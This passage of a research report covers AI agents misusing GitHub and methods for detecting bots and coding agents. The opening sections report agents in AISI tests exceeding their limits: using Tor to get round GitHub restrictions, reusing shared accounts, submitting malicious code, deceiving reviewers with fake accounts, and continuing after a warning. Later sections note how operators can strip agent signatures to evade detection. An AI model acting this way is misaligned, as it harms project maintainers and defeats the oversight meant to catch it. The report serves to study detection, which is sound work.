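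GitHub did suspend one of the agents' accounts during those days, after the account had created several malicious repositories, and an agent appealed the suspension. But losing an account did little to hinder the agents, because they shared accounts and could open new ones. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

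AISI discovered the activity on the morning of 28 July, up to three days after it began, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious pull request. Within an hour, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Monitoring designed to watch the test live could have caught the agent sooner, but AISI had none.

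The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent worked on the myNetwork attack for 34 hours. Anthropic later wrote that the run ended when the model used up its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process, while it was still pressing for approval, so the alert may not have ended the attack.

AISI told GitHub what it had found before publishing its report on 4 August. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms, and the two organisations worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had dealt with. AISI's investigation found no real-world harm from the agents' actions, but AISI said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and the outcome depended on human vigilance.

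It is unclear how much the test conditions explain the agents' behavior. In some runs, AISI mistakenly gave the agents the instructions for the easier range while they worked on the harder one. Those instructions prohibited the intended route, which made the challenge close to impossible within the rules. AISI also never told the agents to leave real people alone, because it assumed their training made this unnecessary. But the mistaken instructions cannot be the whole explanation, since agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

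AISI and Anthropic returned to the question in separate analyses on 23 October. *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the central experiment, in which AISI recreated the session, paused the model just before it submitted the malicious code, and warned it of the risks. The model went ahead, after apparently persuading itself that the target was simulated. During a long task, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into notes. Anthropic hypothesizes that a kind of "momentum" arises when the model later reads those notes and takes its past actions as a sign that someone has approved what it is doing.

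The experiment has a weakness, because a model that concludes the target is simulated may be right when the session is a recreation. Anthropic had urged caution for the same reason about its re-enactment of the PyPI case. In that re-enactment, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Constantin reports that newer models also began the myNetwork attack far less often in replays. The deception is less open to doubt, because it happened in the original run and in public. Anthropic called it "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). In its own four incidents, by contrast, Anthropic had found no attempt to hide evidence and no cooperation between agents.

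### Who noticed

| Case | Who noticed | What gave the agent away | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai Gritun | A developer at Socket | An email from the agent | Within about two weeks |
| MJ Rathbun | A matplotlib maintainer | AI-generated text and the account's profile | At first review |
| hackerbot-claw | Outside security researchers | Pull requests aimed at CI workflows | About a week |
| Fedora | A Fedora quality-assurance developer | Erratic changes to bug reports | 50 days from the first suspicious change |
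| PyPI package | Anthropic | A search of old test transcripts | After the run had ended |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, and separately OpenAI | Intrusion into its servers; odd use of credentials at OpenAI | From the first code run on its servers, 5 days to Hugging Face's disclosure and 8 days to OpenAI's alert |
| AISI tests | A student, and separately AISI | Malware in a pull request; Tor traffic | Up to 3 days for AISI's alert |

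Hugging Face is the only platform in the table that discovered the main activity on its own. GitHub appears in five of the cases and seems to have acted mostly after someone else noticed, except when it suspended one account during AISI's tests. These cases don't show that code hosts are bad at catching agents.

Public cases don't show how often GitHub stops agents from misusing it. Shambaugh wrote about his own experience. Socket and StepSecurity sell security products and gain from publishing what they find, while Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI chose to disclose their own failures. GitHub has no comparable reason to announce that it closed an account an hour after sign-up, and its published abuse figures leave out spam, phishing and malware. If a thousand operators had sent agents to attack projects in February and GitHub had stopped all but three, the public would have heard of the same three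 attacks as if only three operators had tried and GitHub had stopped none.

The table also omits agents that nobody noticed, and these may differ from the ones it lists. All three of the February agents disclosed what they were, in an email, in a profile or with a row of lobsters. An agent that did the same things without identifying itself might still be operating under a developer's name. Even an operator with complete records can overlook a case, as Anthropic did in its first search. AISI said in its August report that it was auditing its past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

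Fedora's case shows that an agent can wear down a maintainer who has correctly objected to a change, and myNetwork's shows that a second fake account can make a careful reviewer doubt sound evidence. Neither case shows how often this happens. Only AISI reported how often nothing went wrong in its tests, with Mythos 5 staying within bounds in 34 of its 43 runs. That rate applies to a model told to break into a network, with its filters off and, in some runs, the wrong instructions. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

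## What did social networks learn from trying to detect bots?

GitHub publishes little about how well it finds misbehaving agents, so the best public evidence on detection comes from social networks. Researchers began building detectors for automated accounts there in 2010, and most have studied Twitter, now called X. They look for social bots, which are accounts controlled by software. Researchers have never agreed on one definition, and many count an account as a social bot only if it also poses as a person or is meant to cause harm.

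### Scoring one account at a time

The best-known detector is Botometer, which a group at Indiana University released in May 2014 as BotOrNot. Davis, Varol and colleagues reported in *BotOrNot* (2016) that the tool had served more than a million requests by early 2016. Given a username, it downloads up to 200 of the account's latest tweets and up to 100 that mention it. From these and the profile it calculates 1,150 numbers, called features, such as the account's age, the number of digits in its name and the gaps between its tweets. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees, then combines the features into a score from 0 (like a human) to 1 (like a bot). Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions that the program has learned from accounts people have already labelled.

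Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, trained the detector on about 15,000 bots and 16,000 human accounts. The bots came from an older study that had caught them with honeypots, decoy accounts that attract spammers. Given a random bot and a random human from that collection, the detector scored the bot higher 95% of the time. This fell to 85% on a newer sample that the researchers labelled by hand. Training on both collections raised it to 94%, so the detector could stay accurate only if people kept labelling new bots.

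The same researchers scored 14 million active English-language accounts and estimated that 9% to 15% were bots. The 9% came from the detector trained on the old bots and the 15% from the one trained on the hand-labelled sample, so the range mostly reflects the different examples used for training. Twitter's own estimate in 2014 was 5% to 8.5%. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) later put the average of several studies at about 12.5%, but that average includes the 9% to 15% estimate, so it isn't independent confirmation.

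At its most accurate setting, the detector wrongly flagged 15% of human accounts and missed 11% of bots. The people it flagged included heavy retweeters, people who tweeted in several languages, and people whose other apps posted to Twitter for them.

### Following the links between accounts

A spammer can rewrite a profile in seconds but can't easily make real people accept friend requests. Several detectors exploit this by looking at the network of friendships instead of the profile. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, describe one called SybilRank, which they tried on 2011 data from Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with 11 million users. ("Sybils" is the research term for fake accounts run by the same party.)

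SybilRank starts from accounts that staff have checked and believe to be real, and divides a fixed amount of "trust" equally among them. In every round, each account divides its trust equally among its friends, so an account with 10 units and 50 friends passes 0.2 to each. If this continued for long enough, every account would end up with trust in proportion to its number of friends, which would not help identify fakes. SybilRank therefore stops early, after a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the number of accounts. By then trust has spread widely among real users, but little has crossed the few friendships that join them to fakes. SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that having many friends is no advantage, and ranks the accounts by the result.

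The researchers checked samples from the bottom of SybilRank's list of Tuenti accounts. Nearly all of the lowest 50,000 accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Higher up, the share dropped to about half and then to a tenth, because fakes with many real friends rank well. Only about 5% of the accounts that Tuenti's users reported were fake. The researchers calculated that staff would need about 570 hours to find 180,000 fakes with the list, and 10,300 hours to find as many from user reports. They intended the list for human reviewers, because automatic classifiers made too many mistakes and people react very badly to a wrongful suspension.

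SybilRank fails when fake accounts befriend real users. Cao and colleagues note that on Renren, a Chinese network, 70% of the fakes caught by another detector had no links to other fakes, so any friends they had were real. *Íntegro* (2017) describes a system that predicts which real users are likely to befriend a fake and uses those predictions in its ranking. According to Boshmaf (2016), its precision at Tuenti, the share of flagged accounts that were fake, was up to ten times SybilRank's. New accounts are also hard to judge because real newcomers, like fakes, have few friends, and SybilRank's designers left very recent accounts out. *Friend or Faux* (2020) addresses this on Facebook with a method that looks at whom new users send friend requests to and how those people respond, and it works after only a few requests.

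### Looking for accounts that act together

Operators often create many bots with one program, so the bots resemble one another. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a four-week contest in early 2015 that showed how much this resemblance helps detection. *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016) describes how six teams searched 7,038 accounts for 39 bots that were spreading pro-vaccination messages. The organisers knew which accounts were bots because the bots came from an earlier experiment. A team gained a point for each bot it found, lost a quarter of a point for each wrong guess, and earned a bonus for finishing early.

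Five teams found all 39 bots, with between zero and nine wrong guesses. The sixth found 38 but wrongly flagged 56 accounts. The winner, the company Sentimetrix, finished 12 days early with one mistake. Its analysts found four bots by inspecting suspicious accounts, then found 25 more by looking for accounts that resembled or were connected to those four. They then had enough examples to train a classifier, which found the last ten. The three leading teams said that machine learning alone was not enough, and no team found the existing Sybil detection methods useful. The contest was easier than real detection in one important respect, because teams learned immediately whether each guess was right.

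Later researchers automated the search for similar accounts. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) reviewed more than 230 detectors and found that by 2018 new ones more often examined groups than individual accounts. One method writes each account's history as a string of letters, with a different letter for each kind of action, and looks for long sequences that many accounts share. People's habits vary more than programs' do, so a large group with nearly the same sequence is probably automated. This method needs no labelled examples, so it depends less on what earlier bots looked like.

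Researchers turned to detecting groups of bots because individual bots had become too convincing. In an experiment that Cresci cites, hundreds of experienced social media users recognised 91% of older bots but only 24% of newer ones. The platforms had removed 60% of the older bots and 5% of the newer ones. Group methods can miss a few loosely coordinated bots, which may leave too little evidence, and can mistake people who organise a campaign together for bots. Cresci also notes that researchers usually build a detector only after a new kind of bot has done damage, and recommends testing detectors in advance against artificial examples designed to fool them.

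### The dispute over false positives

Social scientists used Botometer in hundreds of studies, often by choosing a threshold score and counting every account above it as a bot. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested this practice on 4,134 accounts that were mostly easy to identify as human or bot, including American and German members of parliament and bots that described themselves as bots. They checked the scores daily for three months in 2019. They weighted the sample to contain 15% bots, in line with the high estimate for Twitter, and used a strict threshold of 0.76 from an earlier German study.

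Only 59% of the accounts above the threshold were bots, and the tool missed about 80% of the bots in the sample. When the human accounts were all German politicians, only 24% of the accounts above the threshold were bots. Over the three months, the scores of 7.4% of the politicians crossed the threshold at least once, so a platform that scanned its users daily would wrongly flag more people over time than a single test would.

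Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, re-examined the accounts that studies had counted as bots. The German study had reported that 9.9% of the followers of political parties were bots in 2017. With the same tool and threshold, Gallwitz and Kreil got 51.8% in 2019. They inspected 109 of these accounts, spread evenly down the list, and found no bots. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, which was enough for a score near the maximum. They also examined 121 accounts from a study of vaccine misinformation and found that people ran 116 of them with no sign of automation. Several belonged to doctors and researchers. The other five used some harmless automation.

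Gallwitz and Kreil argue that counting bots this way is circular, because classifying a doubtful account requires an assumption about how common bots are. A researcher who lowers the threshold for labeling an account a bot is in effect assuming that bots are common, and will then find many of them.

Detectors with nearly perfect test results did badly largely because of flaws in the tests, according to Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*. On one of the most popular collections of labelled accounts, they could separate bots from humans with 98% accuracy by asking a single question. One such question worked because the human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters and had all tweeted the word "earthquake". On another collection, checking whether Twitter had verified the account gave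 82% accuracy, about five percentage points below the best published detector.

Hays and colleagues then trained a classifier on all but one of ten collections and tested it on the one left out. In seven of the ten tests, its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on bots and on humans, was between 52% and 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The other three results were better, probably because some collections shared accounts or came from the same research group.

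Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians might have automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians the tool had flagged and found that one had, by linking her Facebook page to Twitter. The developers have a stronger case about how others used their tool, because their website had warned against treating every account above an arbitrary score as a bot. They also released a new version in 2020, which Rauchfleisch and Kaiser agreed was better.

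*Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a broader reply that tries to refute bad arguments from both the field's supporters and its opponents. Cresci and colleagues, some of whom helped develop Botometer, concede that the field suffers from bias and "hyped results". *Social Bots* (2023), a guide for researchers that uses Botometer as its main example, argues that bots remain common and keep changing their tactics to avoid detection.

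The critics have shown convincingly that many published bot counts are worthless, but not that bots are rare. Gallwitz and Kreil wrote that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot, but they examined only accounts that Botometer had flagged, and Botometer would have classified a well-made bot as human. Their evidence also doesn't count against SybilRank, because the researchers at Tuenti checked the accounts it had ranked lowest.

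### What language models changed

A credible example appeared the following year. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing a request. They found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. The phrase alone was weak evidence of a bot, because many of these could have been people quoting or joking about the chatbot. But some of the accounts kept linking to the same three suspicious websites. Those links led the researchers to a network of 1,140 accounts, which they named fox8. The network probably used ChatGPT to write its posts.

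The researchers found the fox8 botnet because its operator had not filtered out the language model's refusals. If the operator had removed them, only the shared links would have remained as evidence. Language models also weaken one of the assumptions behind group detection, that bots with the same operator resemble each other, because a program can now easily give each of a thousand bots its own style and opinions. The bots' purpose is harder to disguise, since accounts that promote the same website must at some point link to it.

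Recent detectors therefore use more than an account's wording. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) uses the record an account builds up over time. It also describes BotBR, a 2025 system that combines several kinds of features with the links between accounts. BotBR's reported results are the best yet on TwiBot-22, a collection of nearly a million labelled accounts. But TwiBot-22 came out in 2022, months before ChatGPT, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a detector can catch accounts run by current models.

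### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 1% of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are abusive. Its detector catches 95% of the abusive accounts and has a false-positive rate of 2%, meaning it wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate ones. It therefore flags 9,500 of the 10,000 abusive accounts and 19,800 of the 990,000 legitimate ones. Only 9,500 of the 29,300 flagged accounts are abusive, a precision of about 32%.

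If *p* is the share of accounts that are abusive, *c* the share of those the detector catches, and *f* the false-positive rate, then precision = *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). *c* is 95% throughout the table.

| Abusive share | False-positive rate | Abusive accounts flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 95,000 | 18,000 | 84% |
| 1% | 2% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
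| 0.1% | 2% | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9,500 | 4,950 | 66% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |

Reducing false positives improves a detector's precision far more than catching more of the abusive accounts. If the detector in the example caught every abusive account, its precision would rise only from 32% to 34%. For 99% of flagged accounts to be abusive, it could wrongly flag only about one legitimate account in 10,000, or one in 100,000 if abuse were ten times rarer. Botometer's measured false-positive rate was 15%, though on a sample with more borderline accounts than Twitter as a whole. At that rate, and with 1% of accounts abusive, about 6% of its flags would be correct.

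A platform that suspended every flagged account in the example would therefore punish two innocent users for each abuser. The same detector could still be very useful to human reviewers. Tuenti's staff reviewed 250 to 350 reports an hour, so they could check all 29,300 flags in roughly 100 hours. About one in three of the flagged accounts would be abusive, instead of one in twenty.

A second check can also make automatic action safer. If the platform ran another detector on the flagged accounts, with the same error rates but mistakes unrelated to the first one's, both would flag 9,025 abusive and 396 legitimate accounts, a precision of 96%. In practice, detectors' mistakes often overlap. Two detectors that both score new accounts with little activity as suspicious will wrongly flag many of the same people.

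### What carries over to code hosts

The arithmetic and the lesson of the earthquake tweets apply to any platform. To measure its detector's precision, a code host has to check a random sample of the accounts it flags on its own service, and repeat the check as agents change. It also has to check some unflagged accounts to find out what the detector misses.

On Twitter, a program posing as an ordinary voter was deceiving people about something that mattered to them. Automation is routine on GitHub, so it is not suspicious in itself. Many of Botometer's warning signs, such as regular timing and posts from connected apps, also describe ordinary maintenance scripts. Researchers have built bot detectors for GitHub too, but GitHub still has to decide which automation to allow.

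Wikipedia allows bots, so it had to decide long ago what they may do, and it has a Bot Approval Group to review them. *The Lives of Bots* (2018) describes HagermanBot, which added missing signatures to other editors' comments. The group had approved it, but within days some editors objected to a program altering what they had written, and one argued that it should sign only for people who had asked. Everyone knew HagermanBot was a bot, but they disagreed about what it should be allowed to do.

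Friendship-based methods would also need substantial adaptation. Friendship on Tuenti required both people to agree, whereas anyone on GitHub can follow an account or send a pull request to a public project. The nearest equivalent to an accepted friend request is probably an accepted pull request, since a maintainer has to approve it. But relying on accepted pull requests could miss an agent like Kai Gritun, which earned several within two weeks by making real improvements, and could wrongly flag genuine newcomers, who have none.

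Group detection is more promising, provided the host looks for the right similarities. Thousands of unrelated developers use the same few agents, so their commit messages and working patterns will look alike even when they aren't coordinating. A shared malicious file or link is much stronger evidence. Orchid's script found about 10,000 malicious repositories by searching for one repeated pattern, much as Yang and Menczer found fox8 through three websites. Group detection works less well against an agent that attacks a single project. In the AISI tests, two accounts praised the same malicious change but shared little else that a detector could find.

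Code hosts have one advantage over social networks, because a reviewer can run suspicious code in an isolated environment and see what it does. Researchers could study a Twitter profile at length and still disagree about whether a person was behind it. Sinan Can Demir settled the myNetwork argument by running the code in isolation, without knowing that the other party was an AI.

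## How can a code host tell that an agent wrote something?

Researchers built the first bot detectors for GitHub to clean up their data. When Golzadeh, Decan and colleagues returned to an earlier study of pull-request discussions, they found that bots had written 20% of the comments (*A ground-truth dataset and classification model for detecting bots in GitHub*, 2020). Most of these bots were maintenance tools that updated software components or checked coding style, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone was using such bots maliciously.

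### Detectors for simple bots

Their detector, BoDeGHa, measures repetition by sorting an account's comments into groups of similar text and counting the groups. A bot's hundred comments may follow three templates, while a person's hundred will mostly differ. To create training examples, the researchers read comments from about 5,000 accounts with the names hidden and labelled 527 as bots. On accounts held back for testing, precision and recall (the share of real cases that a detector finds) both averaged 0.98.

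That result excludes 78 "mixed" accounts, whose human owners let tools post some of the comments. A developer who works through an agent today would belong in that group.

*Detecting and Characterizing Bots that Commit Code* (Dey, Mousavi and colleagues, 2020) presents BIMAN, which examines commits instead of comments. It combines three signals: whether "bot" appears as a separate word in the author's name or email address, whether the commit messages follow templates, and which files and projects the commits change. The template score is one minus the ratio of message groups to messages, so 200 messages that fall into 10 groups score 0.95. Counting commits did not help, because the typical bot had made two and the typical human four.

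The bot detector BIMAN had an AUC of 0.9. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bot above a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the researchers trained two of BIMAN's three tests on 13,150 accounts that they had found by looking for "bot" in the name. BIMAN therefore learned from bots that were openly labeled as bots, and detectors of AI agents have the same problem.

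*Evaluating a bot detection model on git commit messages* (2021) extended BoDeGHa's approach to commits, and *Bot Detection in GitHub Repositories* (2022) describes adding its classifier to GrimoireLab, a set of tools for analysing software projects. All of these detectors work best on programs that repeat themselves, but an agent built on a language model can write a new message for every change.

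### Fake stars

GitHub users can give a repository a star, similar to a "like" on a social network, and some project owners buy stars to look popular. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector called StarScout and applies it to public records from July 2019 to December 2024.

StarScout searches for two patterns. In one, an account stars a single repository and then does almost nothing else. In the other, called lockstep, at least 50 accounts star the same 10 or more repositories, and each repository gets stars from at least 25 of those accounts within 30 days. Sellers have trouble avoiding both patterns because they must either use throwaway accounts or reuse the same accounts to deliver many orders on time. Facebook has used the same algorithm for detecting lockstep against fake likes.

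The two patterns together marked 6 million stars as suspect. Many popular projects had received a few of them, probably because sellers' accounts also star well-known projects to look normal. The researchers therefore kept a repository only if, in at least one month, it received more than 50 suspect stars and these made up more than half of that month's stars. Suspect stars also had to make up more than a tenth of its stars overall. This left 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts.

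StarScout found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts in a malware campaign that other investigators had already exposed. Its precision was harder to measure because nobody can tell whether a star is fake by looking at it, so He and colleagues checked how many of the flagged repositories and accounts had since disappeared from GitHub. About 90% of the flagged repositories had gone, compared with 5% of a random sample, and 57% of the flagged accounts had gone, compared with 3.5%. This is strong evidence against the repositories and weaker evidence against individual accounts, though it partly measures how often StarScout and GitHub's own staff agree.

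StarScout detects bought stars equally well whether people or programs click them, and GitHub forbids them in either case. A StarScout flag is therefore evidence of a rule violation, whereas a BoDeGHa flag shows only that an account is automated.

### Bot accounts and signatures

The simplest way to find an AI agent's work is to look up the accounts that its supplier controls. Devin, for example, opens pull requests under its own bot account. Khosravani and Mockus tested this and three other methods in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), using World of Code, an archive that covers more than 180 million repositories. They checked 92 commits found by account lookup in each of two snapshots, and all had been identified correctly.

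But account lookup misses most of the work of some agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually runs on a developer's own computer and commits under the developer's name, with a line at the end of the message naming Claude as co-author. In the October 2025 snapshot, account lookup found 28,154 Claude Code commits. When Khosravani and Mockus added commits with a line in the message identifying the agent, the total rose to 850,157, of which account lookup had found 3.3%. This total is a minimum because it leaves out commits made under a developer's name without such a line.

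Other agents leave different signatures. Aider, for example, adds "(aider)" to the developer's name in the author field. In an earlier snapshot, this tag revealed 355 developers and 25,215 commits, while only four projects contained an Aider configuration file.

Text signatures produce more false matches than account names do. A search for authors called Claude also finds people called Claude, and Khosravani and Mockus had to narrow their search for OpenAI's Codex because older, unrelated projects use the word "codex". One agent may also quote another's signature. To reduce such errors, *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) accepts an account name as proof only where the supplier clearly controls the account. Otherwise, it requires exact text that the agent is known to produce. With these rules, it counts 2.83 million pull requests by agents.

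Khosravani and Mockus labelled samples by hand to see how often each method was right. These are the results for their April 2026 snapshot:

| Trace | Example | Precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account | Devin's account | 100% of 92 | Misses agents working through a developer's account |
| Line in the commit message | Claude as co-author | 90.5% of 95 | The operator can remove it |
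| Suffix on the author's name | "(aider)" | 86.8% of 38 | Few agents add one |
| Configuration file | CLAUDE.md | 92% of 50 | Doesn't show which changes the agent made |

### Configuration files and branch names

Many developers keep a file of instructions for their agent in the repository, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. Some agents also put their own name in the name of the branch, the separate line of work that holds a proposed change. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) lists such traces for about three dozen tools. In October 2025, a GitHub search for branches with names beginning "codex/" returned about 2.1 million matches.

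A configuration file shows that someone prepared a project for an agent, but not that the agent did anything. In Khosravani and Mockus's December 2024 snapshot, 92,276 projects had an instruction file for GitHub Copilot, but fewer than 0.5% of commits carried any trace of Copilot. In their April 2026 snapshot, 21,078 projects had a Claude file, and 63.6% of these also had a commit with Claude's account or signature. In the other projects with a Claude file, developers may have used Claude without a signature or not used it at all.

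The files are also becoming less reliable evidence of which agent a project uses. By November 2025, at least 19 tools could read a shared format called AGENTS.md. Khosravani and Mockus attribute AGENTS.md files to Codex, which probably overstates how much Codex is used.

Robbes and colleagues also found that about a fifth of projects with agent files tell their version-control software not to upload them, which can hide the files from the code host. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimated, from files and commits together, that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026.

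Unlike the other traces, some configuration files contain a clue about supervision, because they list the actions that an agent may take without asking, such as editing files or running commands. But a developer who grants every permission may still read each change before sending it.

### Counting commits or pull requests

Which agents a researcher finds depends largely on whether they search commits or pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus compared their commit counts with AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five agents. Codex had 814,522 pull requests in AIDev but only 843 commits in the October 2025 snapshot, while Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits.

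The difference comes from how people use the two agents. Codex often works in the cloud and submits a pull request. The maintainer may then "squash" its commits into a single new one, which can erase the agent's name. Claude Code's commits often go straight into the project without a pull request. During the period AIDev covers, its pull request data did not identify Claude Code in 79% of the projects where commits did. Commits identified Codex in only 37 of the 84,704 repositories where AIDev had found it.

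Even a single agent's work can look different in pull requests and commits. Among Devin's pull requests with a standard label, 45% added features and 27% fixed bugs. Among its labelled commits, 21% added features and 46% fixed bugs. If someone trained a detector on Devin's pull requests and ran it on commits, the mix of work would therefore be different. GitHub holds both kinds of record and could combine them.

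### Fingerprints of style

If an agent leaves no signature, its style may still identify it. In January, Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, tested this with a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from five agents in the AIDev dataset (Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code). The classifier used 41 measurements, including the length of the description, the layout of commit messages and the number of comments in the code. Its F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, was 97.2%.

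The classifier could only tell one agent from another. Its data included no pull requests by humans, so it would have assigned a person's work to one of the five agents. Codex supplied 65% of the examples, which raised the overall score, but the classifier recognised only 57% of Claude Code's 458 pull requests.

In August, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) went further by adding 6,618 pull requests labelled as human and removing signatures, links to agents' websites, standard templates and the agents' names. It separated equal numbers of agent and human pull requests with an F1 of 0.89. It scored 0.85 using only the title and description, and 0.65 using only the code. In earlier research on human programmers, by contrast, coding style was the best clue to who wrote a program.

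The new analysis also showed that Codex stood out for its short commit messages, correcting a mistake in the January analysis. Ghaleb had concluded that Codex stood out for its long, multi-line messages, because the number of multi-line messages was the most useful measurement for identifying it. Devin and Copilot had seemed to write multi-line messages largely because their signatures took up extra lines. With the signatures removed, the multi-line share of Devin's messages fell from 84% to 28%, and of Copilot's from 55% to 2%.

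Removing the signatures and other markers hurt detection of some agents much more than others. When AgenTag used only text, its F1 score fell from 0.992 to 0.983 for Codex and from 0.717 to 0.446 for Claude Code. AIDev had identified Claude Code's pull requests by their co-author line, so a classifier that could read that line was partly detecting the marker used to label them.

AgenTag performed fairly well on unfamiliar pull requests. When Ghaleb trained it to tell the five agents apart and tested it on projects it had not seen, its F1 fell from 0.947 to 0.900. When he trained it on the earliest 70% of pull requests and tested it on the rest, its F1 was 0.933. In both tests, scores fell most for the less common agents. AgenTag could also detect when a pull request came from an agent missing from its training data, with an average AUC of 0.84. But all the pull requests date from December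 2024 to July 2025, before several generations of newer models were released.

### Recognising unsigned commits

Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in October for *Agent or Human?*. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established projects, including human commits from before coding agents existed. They used accounts and co-author lines to identify work by Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules, then hid those signatures from the detectors. The main test used only commits from June 2025 to August 2026, all from projects that were not in the detectors' training data. Agents had written 5.9% of those commits.

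One detector used decision trees and 32 measurements, such as the length of the message and the size of the change. Another gave weights to the words in the message and the code. The table shows the AUC of each:

| Test | Measurements | Words |
|---|---|---|
| All five agents, unseen projects | 0.792 | 0.859 |
| Claude Code, against human commits of similar size | 0.543 | 0.600 |
| Copilot, against human commits of similar size | 0.692 | 0.737 |
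| Claude Code, absent from training | 0.702 | 0.524 |
| Copilot, absent from training | 0.706 | 0.630 |
| Claude Code in August 2026, trained on June 2025 only | 0.705 | 0.631 |
| Claude Code in August 2026, trained up to July 2026 | 0.752 | 0.801 |

The detectors mostly picked up how much an agent writes. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for human messages. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same project and month, the detectors did little better than chance at identifying Claude Code. Detectors using only the words in the code had an AUC of 0.716 across all five agents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a current general-purpose model, scored 0.802 on a smaller sample after seeing 16 examples, about the same as the decision trees.

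The word-based detector had an AUC of 0.859, but at the chosen threshold it found half of the agents' commits with a precision of 33%. It correctly flagged about 80,000 commits by agents and wrongly flagged about 160,000 labelled as human, roughly 6% of all the human ones. This base-rate problem also affected Botometer, and it eases as agents become more common. With the same error rates, precision would be about 84% if agents wrote 40% of commits.

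However, those error rates will probably change over time. The measurement-based detector was trained only on data from June 2025 and was not changed afterwards. Its AUC for Copilot was 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 the following May and 0.78 in August 2026, probably because a Copilot template became rarer in commit messages in the spring and then returned. New agents are a bigger problem. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of the training data and set the threshold on the other agents, the same detector found only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits.

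Human commit messages have grown longer since coding assistants appeared, and recent human commits were harder for the detectors to distinguish from agents' work than older human commits were. If a developer writes the code but asks a chatbot to describe it, a detector that relies on the message would presumably classify the commit as an agent's.

### Why operators can avoid these methods

An operator can remove most signatures by changing a setting. Claude Code lets users replace its co-author line with any text, and Cursor lets them turn its line off. Some developers tell their agent in its instruction file never to sign its work. Robbes and colleagues found that more than 40% of projects with some trace of an agent had no such trace in their commits.

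Suppliers' decisions also affect the counts. Horikawa and colleagues note that Microsoft changed the default for crediting Copilot in its code editor in three consecutive releases. A change like that could make Copilot's use appear to rise or fall sharply even if developers worked as before.

A false co-author line is just as easy to add, since it is ordinary text. Someone could credit their own bad code to Claude or to a rival. Horikawa and colleagues recommend recording the agent in signed commit data that survives squashing, which would make the record harder to lose by accident. The record would still exist only if the operator chose an agent that keeps one.

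Style takes more effort to hide, but perhaps not much more. Ghaleb notes that an operator could add an instruction to write plainly, like a human, to the file that holds the agent's other instructions. Neither Ghaleb nor Horikawa and colleagues tested agents whose operators were trying to avoid detection. Both studies used work that agents had openly signed, then hid the signatures. An operator who removes signatures on purpose may change other habits as well.

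### Labels that are partly wrong

Researchers need examples of human work to train a detector, but they can no longer be sure that the examples they have are human. Ghaleb found explicit signs of an AI tool in 334 of the 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labelled as human, or 5%. This counts only pull requests where the developer left the signs in place. AgenTag didn't have access to these signs, yet 39% of the "human" pull requests it rated most likely to be an agent's contained them. Some of the others it rated highly were probably also written by agents, even though they contained no explicit signs.

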